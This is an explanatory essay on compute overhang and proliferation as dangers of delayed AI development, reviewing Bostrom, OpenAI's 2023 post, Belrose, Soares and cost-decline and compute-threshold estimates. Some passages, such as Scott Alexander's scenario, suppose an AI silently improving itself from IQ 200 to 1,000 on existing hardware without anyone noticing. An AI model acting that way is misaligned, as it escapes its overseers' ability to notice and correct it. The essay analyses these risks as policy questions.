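# Compute overhang and proliferation as dangers of long AI timelines

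## What compute overhang and proliferation mean

Compute overhang and proliferation are two reasons why artificial intelligence (AI) might be more dangerous if it becomes powerful later rather than sooner. Most people who write about AI risk assume the reverse, because extra years give researchers time to learn how to control powerful systems and governments time to prepare for them. The overhang argument is that computing power and better methods can accumulate in those years without anyone fully using them, and capability then jumps when someone does. The proliferation argument is that cheap computing and better methods bring dangerous systems within reach of many more people.

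### Timelines, takeoff and effective compute

A *timeline*, in this debate, is the time from now until AI matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work. Many writers call such a system artificial general intelligence, or AGI. *Takeoff* is the period in which AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond it. *Superintelligence*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2014), separates the two with a graph of the best machine's capability over time. Takeoff begins on the graph when the machine reaches the level of a representative human adult, and it ends at "strong superintelligence", a level vastly above the combined intellect of humanity. Bostrom called a takeoff slow if it lasts decades or centuries, moderate if it lasts months or years, and fast if it lasts minutes, hours or days. He pointed out that a person can think takeoff is very far off and still expect it to be very quick. The overhang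 argument goes further and holds that a long timeline would help cause a fast takeoff.

*Training compute* is the number of arithmetic operations that a developer uses to train a model. It equals the money that the developer spends on computing multiplied by the number of operations each dollar buys. *Algorithmic efficiency* is how much capability a given amount of compute yields. It rises as methods improve, and researchers express it relative to a base year: if this year's methods need a tenth of the operations that the base year's methods needed for the same result, algorithmic efficiency stands at 10. *Effective compute* combines all of these:

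effective compute = spending × operations per dollar × algorithmic efficiency

Suppose a developer triples its spending, buys chips that perform twice as many operations per dollar, and uses methods four times as efficient. It performs six times as many operations as before, and its effective compute is 24 times as large. Because the factors multiply, a gain in one can make up for a lack of progress in another. *Superintelligence 27*, a set of notes from an online reading group on Bostrom's book, illustrates this with curves for the board game Go, each showing the combinations of software and hardware that produce the same strength of play. A law that freezes training compute therefore freezes only the number of operations, and effective compute can still grow as algorithms become more efficient.

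*Compute overhang* is the gap between the capability developers have and what they could quickly reach with compute and methods already available. In terms of the identity, it is indicated by the ratio of the effective compute some developer could put behind a new model within a few months to the effective compute behind the best existing model. There is no overhang if the ratio is one, and a large overhang if it is a hundred. The ratio measures inputs, so it doesn't show how much more capable the new model would be.

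### The senses of "overhang"

Researchers use "compute overhang" in different ways. Zach Stein-Perlman (2023) reported in a LessWrong post, *Taboo "compute overhang"*, that he had asked some friends what the phrase meant and got different answers. The most common was that enough hardware for human-level AI already exists. He thought this definition was useless because very little hardware would be enough with arbitrarily good methods, so a claim about sufficient hardware means something only relative to some level of algorithmic progress. He suggested that an overhang exists to the extent that developers could quickly scale up the largest training runs, but he preferred that people drop the phrase or define it every time. One reader replied with at least seven things they used the phrase for, including the chance that researchers have missed easy improvements and the chance that "a couple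 hackers in a garage" make the decisive breakthrough.

For arguments about delay, four situations need separate names.

In its oldest sense, compute overhang means hardware that sits unused for AGI because the right algorithm hasn't been found. The LessWrong wiki entry *Computing Overhang* describes it as a situation in which new algorithms exploit existing computing power far more efficiently than before, so that AGI needs only a small fraction of the available hardware. For example, a data centre could serve video for years until someone finds the missing algorithm, and a week later the same chips could run a thousand artificial scientists.

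When training runs are restrained, by contrast, developers already know how to use the hardware. For example, a treaty could cap the size of training runs for five years while chips keep improving. On the day it lapsed, a company could start a run fifty times larger than any before it.

A similar gap can arise without any rule when developers spend less than they could. For example, a company might train its best model for $50 million when its investors would readily have paid for a $5 billion run. Stein-Perlman's definition covers both this case and the treaty case, because in each the largest runs could soon become much larger.

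*Inference overhang* is the capacity to run very many copies of a model on the hardware used to train it. It arises because running a model, called inference, takes far less compute than training it. A commenter on the blog of AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, guessed that GPT-4 took about 10,000 graphics processors (GPUs) to train and about 8 to run. This overhang requires no delay, since it exists as soon as any large training run ends.

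Part of the confusion has to do with takeoff. Bostrom's discussion concerned what happens after machines reach human level, whereas Paul Christiano, a researcher on AI alignment, described a slow takeoff that is already under way before then. A commenter on Stein-Perlman's post therefore proposed two terms. There is a pre-AGI overhang if someone could invent an algorithm sufficient for AGI before developers have scaled training runs to the largest attainable size. A post-AGI overhang is the gap between the first AGI and a more efficient design that uses the same amount of training compute, which AI researchers working at machine speed might soon find. The commenter thought it straightforward that shorter timelines shrink the post-AGI gap. It seems to me less clear-cut than that

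An AGI that arrives early has less hardware to run on, but it also has fewer years of algorithmic research behind it, so there may be more improvements left to find. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) presents the current form of this idea, in which AI systems that automate AI research start a feedback loop strong enough to overcome diminishing returns. A companion analysis, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, tries to estimate the gap between the software of that time and the effective limits of software.

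### The idea from 2010 to 2014

In *Implications of a software-limited singularity*, Shulman and Sandberg (2010) started from an argument they attributed to Hans Moravec, Ray Solomonoff and Vernor Vinge. It holds that computers with more processing power than the human brain will become affordable within a few decades, and that someone will write the software for human-level AI within about two decades after that, so human-level AI will probably exist before 2060. Critics usually dispute the step from hardware to software, and Shulman and Sandberg asked what follows if those critics are right.

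*Why early singularities are softer* (Sandberg, 2010) summarises their talk. If hardware is the bottleneck, the first human-level AI will appear as soon as a project can barely afford to run it. Little computing power will be left for more copies, and further growth will be limited by how fast hardware is produced. If software is the bottleneck, hardware will have kept improving long after it passed the human level. The first AI will then appear when there is a "hardware overhang", meaning enough spare computing power for its makers to immediately run it faster, make it bigger or copy it many times. An early singularity (a runaway growth of machine intelligence) should therefore be fairly gradual, and a late one sharp. Sandberg concluded that it is hard to argue coherently for a late but smooth singularity.

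His evidence for a software bottleneck was mixed. Hardware had clearly helped in chess, text processing and computer vision. But a billionfold rise in hardware capacity since 1970 and a twentyfold rise in the number of people in computer science had brought no equally radical gain in machine intelligence. He suspected that progress depends on rare insights and on experiments that must be done in sequence, so 10,000 researchers probably cannot do in one year what 1,000 can do in ten.

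Sandberg recommended speeding up only certain kinds of work, and only if a late, sharp singularity looked likely. In that case, he wrote, one should try to remove the limits on software now, which he presumed to be very hard, or hasten the emulation of human brains on computers. He also considered institutions to restrain arms races, and even deliberately slowing Moore's law, the long-run doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, though he asked who would want that.

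Salamon (2011), then at the Singularity Institute, argued that if software is the bottleneck, the hardware available by the time someone writes it may run AI at far more than human speed. She and Luke Muehlhauser called this "computing overhang" in a 2012 chapter, *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import*. Their advice was for safety work to outpace capability work, not for AI to be built sooner.

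Bostrom placed overhang inside a general account of takeoff. He wrote the rate of change in a system's intelligence as

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

where optimization power is the skilled effort that goes into improving the system and recalcitrance is how strongly the system resists improvement. He offered this as a qualitative relation, since nobody had settled how to measure any of the three quantities. Hardware enters through recalcitrance. *Superintelligence 6*, the same reading group's notes on his chapter about takeoff, reports his point that a project might grow by orders of magnitude just by purchasing more machines, and his conclusion that a fast or moderate takeoff is likely.

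Bostrom advised against speeding up hardware progress. According to the summary in *Superintelligence 27*, faster progress brings machine intelligence sooner, allows brute-force methods that require less understanding, and increases the overhang, which leaves people less chance to respond during the transition. He saw one advantage in a larger overhang, a better chance that a single decision-maker ends up in charge of the world and prevents conflict, but he still judged more hardware bad on balance. The exception was under a person-affecting ethics, which gives weight only to people who already exist. Many of them will die this century unless advanced technology saves them, so that view gives some reason to favor speed. Kenzi Amodei, whose disagreements the notes record, questioned Bostrom's verdict because it depends on the risks of waiting without AI being low.

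So the same concept led Sandberg to consider faster software and Bostrom to regret faster hardware. These views are consistent, because an overhang of idle hardware is a gap between hardware and software as both advance, and either faster software or slower hardware would narrow it.

### Three reasons for a long timeline

AGI could be fifteen years away for several reasons. The problem may be so hard that it takes fifteen years even if developers spend all they can and try every promising method. Investment may be slow because companies and governments doubt that larger models will repay their cost. Or a law, a treaty or the developers' own promise may restrain people who could otherwise go faster. Such a deliberate halt or cap on frontier AI development is a *pause*. The amount of unused capability just before AGI could differ between these cases, even if AGI arrives on the same date.

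A hard problem creates an overhang only if developers leave affordable hardware unused until they solve it. Developers who are trying their best buy better chips as they appear, so they are already using most of what they can afford when they succeed. A participant in the *Superintelligence 6* discussion objected to Bostrom that if hardware is cheap and helpful, the builders of machines below human level would want it too, and it would be surprising to find it "still sitting untouched" later. Another participant answered that the right algorithm might be so unlike its predecessors that it fails completely until it suddenly works, but conceded that this sudden step would itself need explaining. Shulman and Sandberg's scenario depends on such a step. In the decade after their talk, developers learned to turn hardware into capability by training neural networks on ever larger clusters, so it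 is less natural than it was in 2010 to picture chips going unused until someone has the right insight.

Slow investment leaves money unspent, and a striking demonstration could release it quickly. But low spending also means fewer companies build chip factories and data centres. When the money comes, developers will have to wait for new hardware before they can spend some of it, unless they can take over chips now used for other work.

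Restraint is the most direct cause of an overhang. Developers know how to train a larger model and can pay for it, and the chips exist, but a rule stops them, so the gap opens as soon as the rule starts to bind. In an invented example, operations per dollar double and algorithmic efficiency rises fourfold during a four-year pause. If the rule forbids all new models, a developer with an unchanged budget has eight times its old effective compute when the pause ends. If the rule caps only the number of operations in a training run, developers can use better methods as they find them, and only the twofold gain from cheaper chips remains unused. *Catch-up growth* is the faster-than-normal progress that might follow a pause, back towards the level developers would have reached without it.

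The size of that reserve depends on whether chip makers and researchers keep up their old pace while the rule is in force. So whether OpenAI was right to say in 2023 that shorter timelines mean less overhang depends on what would make timelines longer.

### Proliferation: building, obtaining and running

*Proliferation* is growth in the number of actors, whether companies, states, criminal groups or individuals, that can build, obtain or run AI at a fixed level of dangerous capability. That level may be one that *frontier developers*, the companies or state projects whose models are among the most capable at the time, passed years earlier. Overhang mainly involves the frontier developers themselves, because it concerns how far the leaders could suddenly advance.

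For building, the identity above gives the price of entry:

spending needed = effective compute needed ÷ (operations per dollar × algorithmic efficiency)

If a dangerous system costs $800 million to train today, and operations per dollar then double while algorithmic efficiency rises fourfold, the same system will cost $100 million. Both factors build up during a pause, so the same process can contribute to both overhang and proliferation. Bostrom linked the two dangers in 2014. According to *Superintelligence 27*, he thought that abundant hardware would give small projects a better chance, and that small projects were less likely to care about safety. The formula leaves out skilled staff, data and knowledge of the methods, and a lack of any of these can stop an actor from building the system even after the computing becomes affordable.

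Someone who obtains a trained system doesn't have to pay to train one. A thief can copy a model's weights, the numerical parameters that training produces, and anyone can download an *open-weight model*, one whose developer has published the weights. A single training run can therefore take a capability from one nobody has to one that anyone with the weights can use on a large scale, as a reply on the AI Impacts blog observed.

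Running the model still takes hardware, though much less than training it. According to the same reply, the absolute cost of inference matters more than its ratio to the cost of training. This seems right for proliferation. If a model runs on eight processors, a group with stolen weights needs only eight to use it, whether the developer trained it on ten thousand or a hundred thousand. Someone who pays to use a model on its developer's servers is in a weaker position than any of these actors, because the developer can refuse requests and cut off access.

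## The case that delay leads to a sudden jump

In February 2023 OpenAI published the post *Planning for AGI and beyond*, one sentence of which became a common target in discussions of the overhang argument. Many people at OpenAI thought that, of the four combinations of short or long timelines to AGI and slow or fast takeoff, the safest was short timelines with a slow takeoff. Shorter timelines seemed to them to make coordination easier, and to make a slow takeoff more likely "due to less of a compute overhang". A slower takeoff would leave more time to work out by experiment how to make AI safe, and for society to adapt.

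A LessWrong copy of the post has this sentence in both the main text and the first footnote. The main text on OpenAI's own page doesn't include it, so OpenAI probably wrote it as a footnote. Either way, it is an aside and gives no estimate of how large the overhang might become or how much slower takeoff would be without it.

In most of the post, OpenAI argues for gradual change on other grounds. It wanted to release a series of increasingly powerful systems, so that governments and the public could get used to each one and nobody would have only one chance to get things right. It also claimed that its best safety work had come from working with its most capable models. But it expected the last stages of the transition to go quickly even if the start was slow, which limits how gradual a takeoff an early start can produce. It also suggested that the most advanced projects may at some point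 need to agree to limit the growth of the compute they use for new models. Such a limit would itself create an overhang, so OpenAI can't have thought that overhang rules out every restraint.

### The argument in four premises

The fullest reconstruction of OpenAI's reasoning comes from outsiders. Hadshar and Lintz (2023), in *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI*, tried to write a version that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, would recognise as his own. Neither of them worked at OpenAI or was in touch with its leadership, and neither fully accepted the conclusion. They added the word "continuous", meaning that capability rises without sudden jumps, because they thought it made the case stronger. The argument runs:

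1. A slow, continuous takeoff is safer than a fast, discontinuous one.
2. A slow, continuous takeoff is more likely if timelines are short.
3. Time during takeoff is worth more than time before it, so it makes sense to give up some early time to get more of it.
4. People can get through short timelines with a slow, continuous takeoff safely.

They argue that gradual takeoff is safer because a sudden jump can carry AI past the safety methods and rules that exist at the time. They also expect researchers to use each generation of AI to help make the next one safe, for example by using GPT-5 to help align GPT-6. This depends more on the size of the steps than on their speed, so it could work even in a fairly quick takeoff, as long as no new model is too far ahead of the one that helps to check it.

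Hadshar and Lintz give two reasons for linking short timelines to a gradual takeoff. First, coordination looked easier in 2023, when the few frontier developers were all Western, than it would after more actors joined them. Second, overhang might have been smaller in 2023 than it would be later. New computing technology could suddenly increase the supply of compute, investors could suddenly provide much more money, or a moratorium on large training runs could let unused capability build up. Only the moratorium is a deliberate delay. The other two could happen with or without a pause, so they are reasons to reach AGI before the next surge in supply, which is a stronger recommendation than not pausing. They concede in a footnote that overhang may not grow if racing intensifies, presumably because developers in a race leave little unused.

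They also concede that a long timeline with an equally slow takeoff would be safer still, because people would have just as much time during takeoff and more time beforehand. Their argument therefore supports giving up early time only if doing so makes takeoff slower.

If the premises hold, a leading developer might do best to use up all the available overhang, even though this brings AGI closer. It might also do better to release a powerful system than to hold it back, since a rival may release something similar later and the public would then face a bigger step at once. Hadshar and Lintz said that whether people could survive even this path was the part they understood least. The case that they could rests mainly on the hope that limited AI systems can do alignment research, and that people can check such research more easily than they can do it.

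### Lost feedback and a fast rebound

Nora Belrose, an AI researcher, made a more detailed case against a pause in *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* (2023). She describes alignment, the work of getting AI systems to do what people intend, as a feedback loop in which researchers observe how a system behaves and correct it when something goes wrong. She thinks neural networks are well suited to this because researchers can read and change every number inside one, while nobody has that kind of access to a brain. She argues that a pause would break the loop by limiting researchers to models no stronger than GPT-4.

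Belrose's evidence is the period before GPT-3 appeared in 2020, which she calls the last "pause". Alignment researchers then had no general-purpose system to study, so they worked on theory and toy experiments. She thinks this work did very little good, and notes that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which led much of the theoretical work, had admitted failure. Afterwards, developers learned to turn raw language models into helpful assistants by training them on people's ratings of their answers. This history supports the claim that having some general-purpose model to study is much better than having none. It is weaker evidence that researchers in 2023, who had barely begun to study GPT-4, would have gained much from a more advanced model, which a pause would have delayed.

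Belrose also argues that AI progress would rebound once a pause ended. She expects governments to leave chip development alone, because graphics processors have so many other uses. Their performance per dollar doubled every 2.5 years between 2006 and 2021. At that rate, a dollar would buy 16 times as much performance after a ten-year pause and 256 times as much after twenty years. If governments lifted the pause all at once, developers could put the whole gain into training immediately. Lifting it in stages would only partly help, she says, because the hardware that developers could legally use would still improve faster than without a pause. She also doubts that governments would manage a careful exit while countries outside the agreement were catching up.

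*Misaligned Incentives in Pause Scenarios*, a dialogue about whether to restrain AI, includes a more general form of this doubt. The character who opposes restraint argues that going fast, though not necessarily safe, is better than the alternative, partly because a pause is unlikely to last and creates destructive incentives while it is in place.

At Belrose's rate, hardware would improve by a factor of only about 2.3 during a three-year pause. A commenter on *Against "argument from overhang risk"*, a LessWrong post critical of such reasoning, estimated a factor of 64 for the same period, assuming that Nvidia would release three generations of graphics cards, each four times as good as the last. The two estimates differ nearly thirtyfold, and neither includes better algorithms or the money that investors might hold back until the pause ended. The size of the gain matters because, as the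 post points out, some people use overhang to argue that a pause would do net harm, and others to argue only that it would help less than one might think. If hardware were the only factor, a gain of 2.3 times would support the second claim much more than the first.

There is also some tension within Belrose's argument. She thinks takeoff will be slow by default because capability follows a power law in training compute, so each further gain requires much more compute than the one before. But those diminishing returns would also make the jump after a pause smaller. The rebound she describes also depends on catch-up growth, which AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* lists as an open question.

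### Whether an early start makes takeoff slower

Scott Alexander, in *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"* (2023), on his blog Astral Codex Ten, guessed at a different mechanism, in which undiscovered methods accumulate. Suppose people can probably cope with an AI with an IQ of 200 but not one with an IQ of 1,000. If researchers have already found most of the easy improvements to algorithms, the AI with an IQ of 200 can get much smarter only with more compute. That takes time, because a company that has just spent $100 million on computers can't quickly raise $1 billion for more, and other people would notice the order. If many easy improvements remain, the AI could find them itself and reach 1,000 on its existing hardware without anyone noticing.

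This is a good reason to want plenty of algorithmic research before AGI arrives. It isn't obviously a reason to want AGI soon, since an earlier AGI would follow fewer years of that research. The argument is much stronger against a ban on research than against a long timeline in which research continues.

Critics doubt that using up today's hardware would prevent a jump. The online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) discusses the question in *Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?*. It considers the argument that the smartest AIs would always need a large share of the world's computers, so no single breakthrough could suddenly unleash thousands of them. The supplement answers that one such AI might be smart enough to discover better algorithms and chip designs, after which thousands could run on the same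 hardware. There is a lot of room for greater efficiency, since a modern data centre uses as much power as a small city and a human being about as much as a large light bulb. And if it is training that takes up the hardware, the same hardware could run many copies of the AI once training ends, which is known as an inference overhang. An early start therefore doesn't guarantee a slow takeoff, but chips left idle for years would still add to any jump that new algorithms caused.

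Change can happen fast when the ingredients are already in place. In *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026), Steve Newman recalls how quickly the World Wide Web went from an obscure technical standard to a household name, because people already had computers and many had modems. But no one had been holding the web back, so the example is closer to the oldest sense of overhang, in which the hardware exists before the idea that uses it, than to the end of a pause.

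A commenter on Hadshar and Lintz's post objected that nobody can choose a slow takeoff, because its speed depends mostly on the technology, but that a company can choose whether to speed up. By the commenter's numbers, acceleration lowers the odds of survival from 1% to 0% if the technology allows a fast takeoff and alignment is hard, and raises them from 5% to perhaps 50% if overhangs matter a lot and alignment is merely tricky. If the two scenarios are equally likely, the odds of survival are 25% with acceleration and 3% without. But the commenter gave no evidence for the 50% figure, and the advantage of accelerating depends on it. If acceleration raised the odds in the second scenario only from 5% to 6%, the overall odds would be 3% with or without it.

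### Whether late time is worth more than early time

Even if delay does shorten takeoff, it may be worth it. Let E be the number of months that a pause adds before takeoff and L the number it removes from takeoff. Let V be the value of one month of takeoff, measured in months of earlier time. The pause then does net harm if

V × L > E

Another of Hadshar and Lintz's readers guessed that a six-month pause now would shorten takeoff by three months, since hardware and algorithms contribute about equally to progress. On that guess, the pause does harm only if V is above 2. A different reader thought that time during takeoff is ten times as valuable for alignment research as time now, in which case a six-month pause would do harm if it shortened takeoff by more than about 18 days. Neither reader had measurements behind these numbers, so anyone can only ask what would make V high or low.

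V is high if people can learn things from advanced models that they can't learn from earlier ones. Alexander's example is that alignment researchers in the 1970s would have learned nothing useful from industrial robot arms. Similarly, someone who stops a chatbot from saying bad words may learn little about stopping an AGI from inventing superweapons. A commenter on one of Soares's posts gave the more concrete example of image-recognition networks. Researchers can't make sense of the patterns detected by small networks trained on handwritten digits, but they mostly can with large networks trained on a wide range of photographs. Someone who had only the small networks could have studied them for a decade without finding this out.

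Hadshar and Lintz extend the point to governments, which tend to regulate in response to events and need time to draft and approve rules once powerful systems are in use. Alexander adds that a "fire alarm", such as an AI killing a few people, could persuade everyone to take the danger seriously. Five years between that event and superintelligence would be far more useful than five months.

However, the alignment researchers Alexander had talked to in 2023 said they were already fully occupied with existing models. One told him that the arguments for acceleration had made sense five years earlier, when there was almost nothing to experiment on. This is second-hand testimony from a few people about models that developers have long since surpassed, but it suggests that V depends on how much researchers have left to learn from the models they have. A better model would help them a lot if they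 have already learned most of what they can from GPT-4, but if they have hardly started, they would gain more from extra time. Alexander noted that OpenAI's argument for gradual release, taken literally, implies that it should wait after each model until researchers and society have caught up.

A more basic challenge is that some work can't be hurried, whatever models are available. *A note about differential technological development* (Soares, 2022) supposes that aligning an AGI takes 1,000 person-years of research. Many people could do 900 of these in parallel, in five-year chunks. The other 100 consist of four chunks that each take 25 years, because every step within a chunk depends on the one before. If AGI is 26 years away, then research that brings it two years closer is fatal, even if it completes all 900 years of the parallel work. Soares thought that many people could share work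 such as observing how existing models behave, but not the work of developing the right concepts for thinking about minds, which might even need a new generation of researchers who grow up with a half-finished theory. *How to parallelize inherently serial theory work*, a LessWrong post inspired by this argument, repeats two of his examples of serial work, Einstein's general relativity and Grothendieck's simplification of algebraic geometry.

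If the sequential work can start now and doesn't depend on better models, a month during takeoff is worth as much to that work as a month before takeoff, so V is 1. A pause that adds six months before takeoff but removes three months during it would then give a net gain of three months.

Several replies to Soares question whether the crucial work has to be done sequentially. Engineering can be divided among people much more easily than mathematics, as rapid technological progress in wartime suggests. A defender of Soares answered that alignment isn't yet an engineering problem, because nobody knows even in principle how to do it. Another reply was that some sequential work can't start until a suitable model exists. If researchers have to see a capable system before they can take the first of ten steps, getting that system sooner lets them start sooner. But this helps only if dangerous systems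 don't arrive earlier by the same amount. One commenter argued for lengthening the interval between understanding roughly how AGI will work and reaching strong superintelligence. Another asked why capability research wouldn't bring the end of that interval forward as much as the beginning.

AI might also do the alignment research itself. Joe Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), considers it very important to try, because making superintelligence safe might take a huge amount of work that people have to finish fast. That would make time with advanced AI extremely valuable. But Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* explains that extra workers, human or AI, help only to the extent that the work can be divided. Two teams that independently write the same paper produce little more than one team would. The article adds that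 better tools for coordinating many AI agents might loosen this limit. AI could also shorten sequential work if it thinks faster than people do. A chain of reasoning that takes a person 25 years would take an AI working at ten times the speed two and a half years, provided that no step has to wait for a slow experiment. But the same AI could also speed up capability research, and takeoff might then be over before the alignment work is done.

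Altman wrote in 2025 that takeoff had already started, a line quoted in TechRadar's *We will learn quickly and course correct*. In 2023, OpenAI's supporters had justified an early start on the premise that the months during takeoff are the valuable ones. If Altman was right, those months are now going by, and the same premise becomes a reason to slow down, as long as the slowdown doesn't remove more months later in takeoff than it adds now.

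## The case that delay puts dangerous AI in more hands

Delay could be dangerous even if no jump in capabilities followed it, because smaller companies, poorer states and perhaps eventually private groups may become able to train a system that only a few companies can afford to train today. This argument depends on how fast the price of a dangerous system falls and whether latecomers can do harm that the leaders cannot prevent. It does not require a view on the speed of takeoff.

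### The falling cost of a fixed capability

Suppose that a dangerous system costs $1 billion to train today, that algorithmic efficiency triples every year, and that a dollar buys 1.4 times as many operations each year as it did the year before. These rates are an illustration, not a forecast. Together they make the same system 3 × 1.4 = 4.2 times cheaper every year, so after five years it costs

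$1 billion ÷ 4.2⁵ ≈ $0.8 million

Most of the fall in price comes from better algorithms. Cheaper chips alone would bring the price down to about $186 million after five years, whereas better algorithms alone would bring it down to about $4 million.

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, give two real examples of such a fall. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. GPT-3 cost OpenAI at least $4.6 million in computing in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed it could match GPT-3's performance for a tenth of the price. The cost fell by a factor of about 3.8 a year in the first example and 3.2 in the second, slightly slower than in the illustration.

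Some newer estimates are much higher. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) looks at models released between 2023 and 2025 and finds that the training compute needed for a given capability fell by a factor of roughly 16 to 60 a year. The familiar figure of three times a year comes from earlier research on 2012 to 2023, which covered only pre-training, the main stage of training. MIRI's estimate is for catch-up, meaning how fast others become able to reproduce an existing capability with less compute. Progress at the frontier may be slower, because followers know the goal is attainable and can train a small model on the output of a larger one.

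The author took a series of scores on an index of ten benchmarks. For each score, the author found the models that had reached it with less training compute than any earlier model had, and fitted a line to estimate how fast the compute needed fell. The median estimate is a 16-fold drop per year, and an average with subjective weights is about 60-fold. As a check, the author compared two of Alibaba's models. The newer one came out about seven and a half months later, did better on most tests, and took roughly a tenth of the compute to train.

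The individual lines range from 2 times a year at one score to about 30,000 at another. In the comments on the LessWrong version of the post, a critic suspected that the results depended on Llama 3.1 and Grok 3, two models whose developers had probably used a lot of compute to make up for inefficient methods. The author removed both, got 16 and 44 instead of 16 and 60, and the critic conceded the point. Other objections still stand. Developers of later models have had more time to tune them to the benchmarks, and newer "reasoning" models need less training compute partly because they use more compute each time they run. The author's best guess is 20 times a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure lies between 2 and 200, and the critic agreed that three is too low. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* puts the fall at several times a year, possibly ten or more, but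 notes that relaxing some statistical assumptions could change some estimates by nearly a factor of ten.

Projecting the higher rates far ahead gives implausible results. At 16 times a year, the $1 billion system would cost less than $1,000 after five years. The rates also come from a period when leading models kept improving and followers could learn from them. During a pause, followers could still copy existing models but would have no stronger ones to learn from, so catch-up might slow.

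The price of running a model has fallen quickly too. According to figures collected in MIRI's post, Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. Estimates based only on the price per token, the fragment of text by which developers charge for use, tend to be higher. OpenAI suggested a factor of 40 a year, and Epoch AI found factors of 9, 40 and 900 at three levels of capability. The estimate of 5 to 10 is probably the better guide to what an attacker would pay, because newer models often produce many more tokens to complete the same task.

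### What a fixed compute threshold misses

Some laws use training compute to decide which models need scrutiny, because regulators can measure compute more easily than danger. The EU AI Act sets its line at 10²⁵ operations, and developers of general-purpose models above that line have to evaluate them and assess their risks. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) defends such thresholds as a first filter but calls training compute "only a very imperfect proxy for risk". The proxy also gets worse with time, because a limit on operations doesn't stop algorithms from improving. If a dangerous system needs C operations when the law passes, the threshold is T operations, and algorithmic efficiency multiplies by a every year, then developers can build the system without crossing the threshold after

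log(C ÷ T) ÷ log(a) years

The table applies this to a threshold set at a tenth of what the dangerous system needs today. It also shows how long the cost of the $1 billion system takes to fall to $1 million if hardware keeps improving by a factor of 1.4 a year.

| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | Time until the system slips under the threshold | Time until the price falls from $1 billion to $1 million |
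|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 2.1 years | 4.8 years |
| 16 times | 10 months | 2.2 years |
| 60 times | 7 months | 1.6 years |

Something like this has already happened with the EU's compute threshold. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations to train GPT-4, which puts it above the threshold, and that the Chinese company Moonshot used 5.8 × 10²⁴ to train Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from January 2026, which puts it below. Yet Kimi K2.5 is much stronger, scoring 148 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, compared with 126 for GPT-4 and 150 for GPT-5. This doesn't make Kimi K2.5 dangerous, but a regulator who relied only on the threshold would examine GPT-4 and miss the stronger model.

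A fixed threshold also catches more models over time, because developers keep spending more on training. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecasts that by the end of 2028 there will be 165 models above 10²⁵ operations and 81 above 10²⁶. A regulator with too few staff would therefore want to raise the threshold, while one worried about proliferation would want to lower it. In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), Heim and Koessler point out that the EU Act defines "high-impact capabilities" by comparison with the most advanced models, so the definition rises with the frontier. This makes sense for finding new dangers, but it doesn't address a capability that was at the frontier three years ago and is now cheap.

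Barnett (2026) argues in *The Closing Window* that even if governments keep lowering the threshold, people could eventually train a dangerous model on clusters too small for anyone to monitor. If a single consumer graphics card were enough, rules that depend on controlling compute would probably become infeasible. Barnett considers algorithmic progress almost impossible to reverse and the spread of hardware difficult to reverse. He warns that no one knows how much of either would be too much, so governments might find out only after it was too late to act.

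Barnett works at MIRI and wants governments to keep the option of restraining AI. He concludes that they should start tracking chips now, and he doesn't suggest building AGI sooner. If the ability to control AI is decaying, it is reasonable to want to act before it is gone, but that could mean either restraining AI early or building it early. The proliferation argument favors building AGI sooner only if early restraint is impossible or wouldn't last.

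### Why more actors could mean more risk

Yudkowsky's "Moore's law of mad science" is a joke about this problem. In the version that Futurist Speaker's *Is Moore's Law for Mad Science Inevitable?* quotes, the minimum IQ necessary to destroy the world drops by one point every 18 months. The numbers aren't serious, but they can illustrate the effect of a falling requirement. If the minimum were 145, about one person in 740 would meet it. After 22 and a half years it would be 130, and about one in 44 would. A steady fall in the requirement leads to a much steeper rise in the number of people who meet it, because IQs near the average are far more common than very high ones. A falling financial requirement would probably have a similar effect, since far more organisations can spend $1 million than $1 billion.

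Bostrom gave a more careful version in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most are harmless or mixed, but there may be a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilization that discovers it. His main example is a world in which anyone could make a nuclear bomb from common materials. In fact a bomb needs enriched uranium or plutonium, which few groups can obtain, but physicists couldn't have known this before they did the physics. Bostrom's hypothesis is that at some level of technology devastation becomes almost certain, unless societies get much better at stopping individuals from doing harm and at cooperating globally. He reasons that human motives vary, so some people among millions want to cause mass destruction even if none of a few governments does. Bostrom doesn't claim to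 know that the urn contains a black ball, and whether cheap AI would be one is a separate question.

The effect of numbers alone is easy to calculate. If each of n actors has a probability p of causing a catastrophe, and their chances are independent, the probability that at least one of them does so is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p = 1%, this gives about 5% for five actors and 39% for fifty, even though none of the fifty is more reckless than the original five.

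Good intentions may not help much, because of what Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg call the unilateralist's curse. Suppose that fifty developers must each decide whether to release a system that is in fact unsafe. Most of them see the danger and hold it back, but one release is enough, and it will come from whoever underestimates the danger most. In a larger group, the most optimistic judgement is likely to be further from the truth, even if the average judgement is accurate. If each developer has a 1% chance of making this mistake, the same formula again gives a 39% chance that at least one of them releases the system.

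However, the assumption of independence matters a lot. If all fifty developers rely on the same flawed safety test, they will all be right or all be wrong, and the chance that at least one is wrong stays at 1%. Real developers read the same papers, hire from one another and sometimes start from the same published model, so their mistakes probably overlap. If so, the chance that at least one of the fifty is wrong lies between 1% and 39%. Overlap is less reassuring when the danger is deliberate misuse, because one terrorist group's lack of interest in a weapon is little evidence of another's.

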